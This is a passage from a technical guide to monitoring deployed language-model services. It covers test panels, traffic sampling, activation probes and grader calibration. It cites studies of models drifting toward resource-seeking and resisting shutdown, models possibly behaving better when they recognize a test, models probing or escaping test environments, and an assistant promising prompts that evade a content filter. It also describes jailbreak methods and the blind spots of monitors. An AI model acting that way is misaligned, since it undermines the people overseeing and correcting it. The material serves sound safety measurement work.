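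*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for detecting any change in a model. At temperatures near zero, a prompt with two equally likely first tokens is extremely sensitive to small changes, while a prompt with one clear favorite reveals almost nothing. A panel should therefore include many prompts that sometimes succeed. It should also include some that the system always refuses, because these can catch severe failures. As with replayed failures, the baseline should come from fresh answers, not from the runs used to choose the prompts.

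### How often to run it

A full run uses 2,200 answers, or 0.22% of the invented service's daily traffic, so the operator can do one every day and another after each planned change. Between runs, a smaller test can check whether anything has changed. Stability Monitor, a tool that Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends 800 very short requests every few hours and compares the distribution of answers with a baseline. In a test with hourly runs, its developers made unannounced changes to a model. The tool detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision on the next run. It took 18 runs to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

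These checks do not show whether a change matters for safety. Stability Monitor flagged one provider of the model Kimi K2 on nearly every run in November 2025, while the developer's own service showed no changes. An alert from such a tool is a good reason to run the full panel early, but it doesn't show that the defenses have weakened.

These tests are most useful to businesses that build on another company's model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked two of the providers about the changes, neither would share details.

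### The bare model or the whole path

The panel should normally run through the whole production system, including the system prompt, classifiers and serving software that users get. According to Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5*, the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and updates to the chat service's system prompt largely fixed the problem. Testing the model alone would overstate the problem for users of that service, but would be more accurate for a business that uses the model without that prompt.

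Faults can also arise outside the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes degraded answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Chauvin and colleagues note that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to the postmortem, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

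An average can hide a partial fault of this kind. If a bug doubled the success rate from 10% to 20% for 16% of the invented service's requests, the panel's average would rise only to 11.6%, which is too small a change to detect in one run. The operator should spread test requests over all regions and server types, and record which server answered each one.

Testing the bare model, without its filter, is still worthwhile because a strong filter can hide a decline in the model's own resistance to attacks. If the attack success rate rises from 20% to 40% on the bare model but stays at 10% on the full production system, users are no worse off yet, but the service depends much more on the filter. Testing the bare model weekly would reveal this change.

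### Keeping tests apart from real use

The operator should send test requests from dedicated accounts and tag each one in its metadata, where the logging and accounting systems can read the tag but the model, classifiers and graders cannot. If the tag were in the prompt, the system might treat tests differently from real requests. The operator should also switch off any cache that stores answers to identical prompts during tests, because a prompt sent four times could get the same stored answer each time.

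Analysts have to exclude tagged requests from usage figures and from the violation rate. In the invented service, the panel's exploits produce about 120 violations a day. Counting them with the 200 real ones would raise the apparent rate from 20 to about 32 per 100,000. The software that bans abusive accounts should still assess the test accounts, but log any ban instead of carrying it out, so that the operator can test the software too.

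As in shadow runs, tools must not take real actions. Test accounts should have access only to dummy data and simulated tools, and the tool server should reject any tagged request for a real action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that serves as a further safeguard in the company's own evaluations. It checks whether a model aggressively probes or tries to escape the test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. If so, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

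Finally, the tag must stay with the request in every copy of the logs, so that the team preparing training data can remove the request. Tags can get lost when people export or reformat data, so that team should also search for the text of the panel's prompts. A business that tests another company's model has less control over the logs. Maple and colleagues limited their first release to open-weight models partly to control who kept the prompts, and partly because a provider's terms may forbid adversarial testing. A business should get the provider's permission before testing and ask for zero data retention on the test account.

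### Measuring the panel's noise and sensitivity

The formula for standard error accounts only for random variation in the model's answers. Servers, graders and web pages can vary too, so the operator should measure the noise directly by running the panel perhaps 20 times on an unchanged system, at different hours and on different servers. In the invented service, chance alone should give the runs a standard deviation of at most 0.87 points. If the measured figure is 1.5, something else is varying, and the operator should find the cause or accept that the panel is less sensitive.

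The grader may be that cause. Larsen looked at prompts to which a model had given five identical responses. The grader labelled those responses inconsistently for 1 of 643 prompts with one model and 9 of 154 with another. A grader can also change over time. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations, warns that a provider may replace the model behind a grader without notice, so the system records the grader's identity with every run. Regrading a stored batch of old responses would reveal an unannounced change.

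To measure the panel's sensitivity, the operator weakens a private copy of the system by a known amount. Suppose switching off the output filter raises the invented service's success rate from 10% to 40%. Sending a random tenth of the panel's requests through the unfiltered copy should then give an overall success rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. If the operator repeats this many times, a comparison of two runs should detect the change about two times in three. If the detection rate is much lower, the panel is less sensitive than the formula suggests.

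### The disposition drift study

Kaplan (2026) used both kinds of calibration in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three sets of prompts. Thirty questions asked whether a model would seek resources or influence beyond what its task needed, and another 30 asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. The third set was 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

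In the noise test, each version of a model answered every question twice. On the resource-seeking questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better grader would. The unmodified Qwen's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a test on a single server would have underestimated the noise.

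For the known alterations, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The baseline was a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. With the resource-seeking questions, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier tests without reasoning. With the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a small panel of forbidden requests can miss smaller shifts.

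With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable shift on the resource-seeking questions until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than the baseline. An operator that offers several reasoning settings therefore needs to run its panel of test prompts on each one.

A preliminary run with 47 questions on seven dispositions suggests that a single overall score can hide large changes in individual dispositions. After fully harmful training, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise, so the run detected no overall change. But the score for resource-seeking worsened by about 18 points, and the score for accepting shutdown or modification worsened by about 16, though the second result was borderline. If the seven dispositions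 have equal weight, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by less than 3 points.

Picking the two largest drops out of seven exaggerates the effect, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both. With reasoning on, resource-seeking again clearly worsened, by 12 points, but the result for accepting shutdown or modification was not robust. The finding is strongest for one disposition in one small model. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, saw a similar pattern in a small trial with 25 coding prompts. Across several Claude models, database and login code stayed stable while structured output changed more. An operator should report each type of payload and exploit separately but expect some of those results to change by chance.

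### Planted cases in the review queue

The operator can test whether graders or human reviewers recognize violations, which calibrating the panel doesn't show, by planting known violations in the review queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 80 of 100, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. The operator should also plant harmless responses, since a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every violation.

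Kaplan tested a grader for medical advice in a similar way, using published answers to 200 questions. The grader labelled every correct answer safe but only 77% of the harmful answers harmful, so the study's reported rates of harmful advice are too low.

If the planted cases are all violations that the same grader found earlier, the measured catch rate will be too high, because violations the grader missed can never enter the test. User reports and careful human reading of the panel's answers are better sources. Planted cases should look like the rest of the queue but carry a hidden tag, so that analysts can remove them before calculating the violation rate. They should also be few, because real violations are rare and reviewers who see planted ones every hour may become more alert than usual.

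Planting cases in the review queue tests only the review. To test the earlier steps, the operator can send known attacks through the live service and trace how many reach the queue. With a 5% random sample, only about 10 of 200 successful attacks would reach it, and even perfect reviewers would miss the rest.

### How panels fail

A panel of test prompts loses its value if the system learns them, which can happen when logs leak or engineers fix the exact prompts that failed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten safety classifiers, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts compared with public ones and suggests contaminated training data as a possible cause. The new prompts may also simply have been harder. Rewording the old prompts does not show which explanation is right, because models also often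 succeed on a paraphrase after failing on the original, as *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out.

A better check is to split the payloads at random before the first run. The operator tests both halves once, then uses one every day and sets the other aside. Suppose that both halves succeed 10% of the time at first, and that a year later the daily half succeeds 4% of the time and the reserved half 9%. Most of the apparent improvement is then specific to the daily prompts.

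A system may also behave better when it recognizes a test, as models often can. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. The resource-seeking questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. This suggests that recognizing a test doesn't hide accidental changes, but it doesn't rule out a model hiding its behavior on purpose. Operators can make panel prompts more realistic by copying the length, spelling mistakes and earlier turns of real conversations.

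Old attacks also stop working. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of attacks, partly because newer models resist them better. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, found that familiar wordings of harmful requests succeeded 3.84% of the time across 31 models, compared with 55.75% for rewritten versions. The success rate of a panel of old attacks can therefore stay near zero while the system becomes more vulnerable to current ones. When a panel becomes outdated, the operator should build a new one and run both for some weeks, so that it can tell a difference between the panels from a change in the system. Replacing a few prompts in the old panel would break the comparison with earlier runs.

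## Choosing which live requests to examine

Carefully labelling a million live responses a day would be very expensive, so the operator labels a sample to measure the violation rate. How it draws the sample determines whether it can use the labels to estimate a rate or only to find examples of violations. Either way, the results exclude traffic that the operator is not allowed to keep, such as requests under zero data retention contracts.

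### Uniform samples and the rule of three

In a uniform sample, every response has the same chance of selection. The share of violations in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the violation rate, and it doesn't depend on which responses a classifier would flag. The operator can also use the same sample to estimate rates for each language, application or type of account, though each of these estimates uses fewer labels.

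Uniform sampling finds few violations because they are rare. A sample of 5,000 responses from the invented service contains one violation on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. A sample with exactly one gives an estimate of 20 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 111. The relative error is roughly 1/√*k* when the sample contains *k* violations, so an error of 10% requires 100 violations, or 500,000 labels. *SCARCE* (2026), which presents a method for studying rare failures, gives similar figures of one to ten million samples for rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

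A sample with no violations still limits how high the rate can be. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent responses contain no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about −ln(0.05)/*n*. Since −ln(0.05) is very close to 3, the 95% upper bound is

*p* ≤ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. If 5,000 labels show no violations, the upper bound is 60 per 100,000, three times the invented service's real rate. Sheahan and Carroll use the same reasoning to calculate that a behavior with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the 100,000 public conversations they replayed. The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the grader recognizes every violation in it.

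### Sampling by classifier score

If a cheap classifier scores every response, the operator can use more of its labels where violations are likely. In stratified sampling, it divides the traffic into groups (strata) by score and labels a random sample from each. The overall rate is the sum of each stratum's rate times its share of traffic:

*v* = *W*₁ × *r*₁ + *W*₂ × *r*₂ + …,

where *W* is the share and *r* is the rate in the sample. Suppose that the top-scoring 1% of the invented service's requests hold 180 of the 200 daily violations, and that the operator divides 5,000 labels equally between that 1% and the rest:

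| | Top-scoring 1% | Remaining 99% |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests a day** | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| **Violations a day** | 180 | 20 |
| **Violations per 100,000** | 1,800 | 2 |
| **Labels** | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| **Violations expected among the labels** | 45 | 0.05 |

If the operator finds 45 violations in the top 1% and none in the rest, the estimate is 0.01 × 45/2,500 + 0.99 × 0, or 18 per 100,000. The standard error from the top 1% is only about 2.7 per 100,000, compared with 20 for a uniform sample of 5,000. But by the rule of three, the upper bound for the remaining 99% is 3/2,500, or 120 per 100,000, which would mean almost 1,200 violations a day. Stratifying therefore gives a much more precise estimate of the violations that the classifier ranks in the top 1%, but leaves the number it misses highly uncertain.

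*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which recommends stratified sampling to online platforms, points out that a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but it can be far off on any one day. On about 95% of days, the operator in the example finds no violations in the sample from the remaining 99%, and the estimate is about 18 per 100,000. On most of the other days, the operator finds one violation there, which adds 0.99/2,500, or about 40 per 100,000, and raises the estimate to 58. The average is the correct 20, but an operator might easily dismiss the jumps as errors.

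The usual formula for the standard error also misleads here because it treats a stratum with no observed violations as having no uncertainty. Suppose a new exploit that the classifier doesn't recognize raises the violation rate in the low-scoring 99% of requests to 50 per 100,000. A sample of 2,500 labeled requests from this stratum would still have a 29% chance of containing none of these violations. The operator would then report 18 per 100,000, with an interval of about 13 to 23, when the real rate was about 68. The operator should therefore always report the rule-of-three bound for the low-scoring stratum next to the estimate.

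To bound the violation rate in the rest at 3 per 100,000, the operator needs about 100,000 labels with no violations among them. Since the real rate there is 2 per 100,000, the operator would probably find a couple, and finding two would raise the bound to 6.3 per 100,000. The operator could collect these labels at 2,500 a day for 40 days, but the bound would then apply to the average over that period, and an exploit that appeared yesterday could go unnoticed. A model can label 100,000 responses in a day, but if it wrongly flags even 0.01% of them, it will produce ten false violations for every two real ones.

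The score should not come only from the filter that guards the live service, because that filter has already blocked the exchanges it scored highest. Most violations that reached users are therefore ones it scored too low. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a separate classifier for reviewing logged conversations. In its developers' benchmark, when each model could flag at most 5% of safe items, the classifier caught 93.2% of harmful responses but only 78.6% of harmful requests, which suggests scoring the response as well as the request. Reasoning models prompted to do the same task performed much worse under this limit because their scores clustered near 0 or 1. Sampling also needs scores that are spread out enough to rank responses.

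### Giving each request its own chance of selection

The operator can also let the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing service Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to forbidden content. It draws each item with a probability proportional to

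*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε),

where *C* is the number of views and *s* is a risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how much the views and the score matter. The small constant ε keeps every item eligible, however low its score. In a chat service, each response normally has one reader, so only the part in brackets matters.

To correct for the unequal chances, the operator divides each violation by its probability of selection. With *m* draws from *N* responses, the estimate is

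*v* = (1/*m*) × Σ *y*ᵢ / (*N* × *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of drawing response *i* and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If a violation was ten times as likely to enter the sample as it would have been under uniform sampling, it counts as a tenth of a violation.

At Pinterest, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 over sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, a γ of 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and a γ of 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But at a γ of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at a γ of 1, because a few low-scoring items then get very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate, the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%, but the interval widened by up to 63%. Violations were 25 times as common in the simulation as in the invented service,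 so an operator should not expect the same gains.

Drawing part of the sample uniformly at random limits the error that a bad score can cause. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which audits the labels that language models give to online comments, draws a fixed share of each batch this way. If that share is a fifth, the variance of the estimate is at most about five times that from a fully uniform sample, even if the model guiding the other draws is badly wrong.

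Some selection methods are designed to find useful cases rather than measure a rate. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its reasoning model should assess. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluations. An operator can find many violations this way, but can't calculate the overall violation rate from them unless it knows each conversation's chance of selection.

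### Screening all traffic with signals from inside the model

Scoring every request must add little computation, so probes of the model's activations are an obvious choice. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation.

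In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate probe on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, scores every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so a score can reflect earlier messages. The team trained it on over a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations, most of them long tasks in which a model used tools. About half came from real deployments, and the rest came from automated attacks and outside vendors.

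The team set the alert threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, then tested it on 6,282 new conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. With a stricter threshold, set to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught only 65.0% of harmful passages. At that threshold, it flagged 92.1% of the harmful conversations that the team had generated but 72.7% of those from real deployments. An operator who tests a probe only on simulated attacks is therefore likely to overestimate how well it detects real ones.

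False alarms were less of a problem in ordinary use. At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and caught 92.5% of the harmful conversations from deployments. This performance is about as good as that of the invented service's classifier, which puts 90% of violations in the top 1% of traffic. But the probe's two figures come from different datasets and cover only cyber misuse. At low false-alarm rates, all three language models the team tested were more accurate than the probe at ranking isolated harmful requests above harmless ones.

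A language model also produced all the training and test labels. The 93.1% therefore measures agreement with those labels, and a harmful passage that the probe failed to flag doesn't count as a miss if it was also labelled harmless. Some disagreements were labelling errors. When the team read passages that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, many of those in otherwise harmful conversations did seem harmful. Low-scoring traffic still needs to be randomly sampled and labelled by a source that doesn't share the probe's blind spots.

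Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks by an automated agent, which had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts. The probe flagged all but 87 of these successes by the end of the response. If every flag had blocked the attack, the success rate would have fallen from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the agent received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. The 87 missed attacks also covered 16 of the 88 forbidden tasks. In the invented service, missed attacks like these would fall in the low-scoring 99%, where the operator is least likely to find them.

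The probe's overhead depends on how the operator runs it. With 64 users sharing a copy of Beam on four graphics processors, running the probe on one of those processors reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%. In these tests, users received each token only after the probe had scored it. An operator who needs the scores only for sampling can send tokens before the probe scores them.

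*Undercurrent* (2026), software for running probes on live traffic, supports both uses. Its inline probes can stop a response, while its asynchronous probes run separately. Because a server processes parts of many requests at once, the software also tracks which activations belong to which request. A mismatch would give a conversation another conversation's score and put it in the wrong stratum. The operator can use the same scores to decide which exchanges a stronger classifier should check, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

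### Complaints and other user reactions

User complaints are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, including refusals of harmless requests. They don't reliably measure the violation rate, because most users who see a problem may never report it. Dobi and colleagues add that some users don't report forbidden content because they were looking for it. At Pinterest, the measured rate of forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

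Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method that uses negative reactions even when users don't complain. It doesn't require a list of failures to look for. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this, and pick out those where the user's mood worsened. They then consider whether the assistant did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote evidence from the conversation. Finally, they group the problems to reveal patterns.

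Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should clear cells or remove whole rows. The assistant wrote code that removed whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. A grader who saw only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem.

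The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is a useful check, but rediscovering known problems is weaker evidence than confirming new ones, and Sheahan doesn't say how many new ones were confirmed. In a separate test on real conversations and human-written attacks, GPT-5 was better at finding problems than the earlier OpenAI model o3, which was better than the still earlier o1. An operator therefore has to keep the same judge, as with any grader, when comparing results over time.

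A signal that identifies conversations with double the risk of a violation is useful for discovering new kinds of failure, but not for finding most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. They would contain only about 10% of all violations, whereas the 1% of requests ranked highest by the invented service's classifier contain 90%.

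The method has a more basic weakness against deliberate attacks, because a user whose exploit works has received the answer they wanted and has no reason to complain. In one of Sheahan's examples, the assistant polished messages asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge model picked up the conversation because the messages themselves expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". In another, the assistant promised that its prompts would get past a content filter, and the user became frustrated when they didn't. If the prompts had worked, the judge model would have had no frustration to detect.

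Frustration is therefore better evidence of failed attacks than of successful ones. An operator could still look for users who complain about several refusals and then suddenly stop. Some will have given up, but others may have found an exploit.

### Sampling sessions and accounts

Reviewers need the whole session to see such a pattern. Reading the whole session also helps them find harm that came before the first alert. In the probe study, the first alert came after the first harmful passage in 795 of the 2,828 harmful test conversations (28%). The best score for choosing sessions may also differ from the best score for choosing passages. When Alfano and colleagues trained probes on one label per conversation, the probes became slightly better at identifying harmful conversations but much worse at locating the harm within them.

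Sampling accounts instead of requests can show what share of users received at least one violation. Dobi and colleagues call the equivalent measure *user reach*. They suggest sampling users first and then some of each user's views, but leave the details to future work. A uniform sample of accounts gives the same weight to a person who asks one question as to a program that sends 10,000 requests. If the operator examines every request from the sampled accounts, it should estimate the violation rate by dividing their total violations by their total requests, rather than averaging the accounts' separate rates.

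For the same number of labels, an estimate from a random sample of accounts is usually less precise than one from a uniform sample of requests, because violations cluster in a few accounts. Suppose ten accounts each cause ten of the invented service's 100 daily attack violations. A random 0.5% of requests has a 39% chance of including at least one violation, while a random 0.5% of accounts has only a 5% chance of including an attacker, though it would then include all ten of that attacker's violations. Both samples require about 5,000 labels on average, but the variance of the estimated number of attack violations is ten times as high when the operator samples accounts.

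It is therefore better to sample requests to measure the rate, and to check an account's other requests once a violation appears. In this example, reviewers who found one attack violation in the sample would find nine more by checking the same account, which could help them understand the exploit. The operator has to leave those nine out of the estimated rate because it looked for them only after finding the first. Checking accounts is much less useful against an attacker who opens a new one for every attempt.

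## Labelling responses and correcting for labelling errors

Even with a good sample, the measured violation rate depends on how accurately responses are labelled. Violations are so rare that mislabelled responses can outnumber them even when the labelling error rate is low.

### A label scheme

The examples below come from the crime-novel assistant, whose policy forbids revealing the murderer in a new book.

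| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Full refusal** | The system declines a forbidden request and offers nothing else | "I can't reveal the ending" |
| **Safe redirection** | The system gives something permitted in place of what the user asked for | A summary without spoilers |
| **Partial answer** | The response gives some of what the policy forbids | A hint that the murderer is one of two sisters |
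| **Violation** | The response gives what the policy forbids, whether or not the user asked for it | The murderer's name |
| **Harmless request wrongly refused** | The system declines a request that the policy allows | A refusal to say who wrote the book |
| **No valid label** | The grader returns nothing usable | An empty reply from the grader |

Everything else is an ordinary answer. When a filter cuts off a response during streaming, what remains is often a partial answer. The operator has to decide in advance whether these cut-off responses count towards the violation rate, because changing the rule later would make the rate jump.

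A grader can answer three simpler questions instead of choosing among these labels directly: whether the policy forbids what the user asked for, whether the system declined, and whether the response contains none, some or all of the forbidden content. Software can then work out the label from the answers, and the operator can redefine a label later without grading every response again.

### Why matching refusal phrases fails

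The cheapest way to label responses is to search each one for phrases such as "I cannot" and count an attack as successful if none appears. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses this method, with a list of 30 phrases, as its main measure of attack success on about 215,000 responses, because it is free and instant and always gives the same labels.

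Phrase matching can also be very inaccurate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. Phrase matching counted 144 of its 150 attempts (96.0%) as successes, more than for any other attack. A language model that graded the answers against a written rubric counted only 4 (2.7%), fewer than for any other attack. When the team read 50 of the responses, 31 were just the request translated back into English, with neither a refusal nor an answer.

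Phrase matching wrongly labels a response as a refusal when it says "I cannot recommend this" and then complies. It also misses unusual refusals. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example "I think it's illegal to do so", which would be labelled a successful attack under a standard phrase list. This is a serious problem for monitoring refusal drift, because a new model may word its refusals differently. The measured refusal rate would then drop sharply even if the new model declined the same requests.

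### Separate labels for refusal and harm

A general moderation classifier cannot replace a grader that reads the request and the response together. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can be polite. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation tool agreed poorly with human judgments of attack success, often because irrelevant material such as role-play or code caused errors.

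Some graders also flag refusals as harmful. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) took transcripts of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks and made copies in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models, monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation typically gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. With such a grader, a surge in attacks would look like a surge in violations even if the system refused every attack.

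Combining the two labels in one score can hide violations too. StrongReject, a widely used grading rubric, calculates

*z* = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and convincing the answer is. If a response opens with an apology, then gives the forbidden instructions, and the grader calls it a refusal, the score is zero whatever the instructions contain. With separate labels, the same response would count as a violation.

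### Checking a grader against people

To validate a grader, the operator has at least two people label the same responses independently, without seeing the grader's labels. They settle disagreements by a fixed rule, and the operator compares the final labels with the grader's. *Sensitivity* is the share of violations that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-violating responses that it leaves unflagged. Overall agreement is nearly useless in live traffic, because a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the human labels on 99.98% of the invented service's responses.

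Mu compared six published graders with human labels on two sets of responses to attacks. JADES, which splits the forbidden request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in the first set and 95.2% of 330 in the second. StrongReject came second on both. JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, did much worse. Only 64.7% of the responses it flagged in the second set were successful attacks. The first set may have favored JADES because its developers built that set, but JADES also did best on the second set, which a rival grader's developers built.

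JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks in the second set. At that rate, the invented service would get about 3,900 false flags per 100,000 responses. The real number should be far lower, because that set leaves out refusals and concentrates on ambiguous answers, while most live traffic is plainly harmless. Operators therefore have to measure a grader's specificity on their own traffic rather than take it from a benchmark.

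Human labels also contain errors. Three people labelled each response in Mu's first set, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The definition of harm matters even more. The grader HarmBench agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of that set, but when *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 responses that HarmBench had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. The reviewers' written instructions should therefore quote the operator's own policy and include examples of borderline cases.

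### Correcting the violation rate

If the operator knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the rate that the grader reports. As with a filter's flag rate, the observed rate is the true rate × sensitivity plus (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models used as graders.

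Suppose the invented service's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The first column of figures shows its results. In the second, specificity has fallen to 99.88%, but the operator still uses 99.9% in the formula.

| Per 100,000 responses | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.88% |
|---|---|---|
| **Real violations** | 20 | 20 |
| **Real violations flagged** | 18 | 18 |
| **Harmless responses flagged** | 100 | 120 |
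| **Total flagged** | 118 | 138 |
| **Share of flags that are real** | 15% | 13% |
| **Corrected rate** | 20 | 42 |

The first corrected rate is (0.00118 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.0002, which is 20 per 100,000 responses. In the second case, the grader wrongly flags one more harmless response in every 5,000, and the corrected rate more than doubles. The operator would think an attack was under way although neither the system nor its users had changed. An unnoticed fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would matter much less here, lowering the corrected rate only from 20 to about 18 per 100,000.

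*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020), a paper on COVID-19 surveys, identifies two weaknesses of the formula. It often gives negative rates, and it treats sensitivity and specificity as known exactly when they are only estimates. Both problems can arise in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to study reviews of scientific papers. Its classifier was right on 91 of 94 negative cases, an estimated specificity of 96.8%, so the formula gives a negative rate, which is set to zero, whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. With that estimate of specificity, the invented service's corrected rate would always be zero.

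Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in both error rates. With *v* for the true rate, *f* for the observed rate, *S*₁ for sensitivity and *S*₀ for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)² × *S*₀(1 − *S*₀)/*m*₀ + *v*² × *S*₁(1 − *S*₁)/*m*₁] / (*S*₀ + *S*₁ − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of responses graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of responses that people labelled as non-violations and violations to check the grader. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That width is adequate for many benchmarks, but it is 500 times the invented service's violation rate.

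For the invented service, the second term dominates. People would have to label about 500,000 harmless responses to keep the standard error from specificity alone down to 5 per 100,000. If they labelled the same number of random responses instead, they could estimate the rate directly, with a standard error of only 2 per 100,000. At such a low rate, the correction formula is useful for checking how fragile the estimate is, but not for reducing human labelling.

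It is much cheaper for people to check a random sample of the flagged responses. The estimate is then

true rate = observed rate × share of flags that people confirm / sensitivity.

Suppose the grader labels 850,000 responses and flags about 1,000, or 118 per 100,000, and human reviewers confirm 153 of the flags. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.9, the estimate is 118 × 0.153 / 0.9, or 20 violations per 100,000 responses. Its standard error is about 1.6 if the sensitivity is right. If specificity slips to 99.88%, reviewers confirm a smaller share of a larger number of flags, and the estimate stays at 20. Sensitivity is hard to measure because the grader misses only about 2 violations per 100,000 responses. Planted cases can help, though they may be easier to recognize than the violations the grader misses in real traffic.

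### Detectors at realistic base rates

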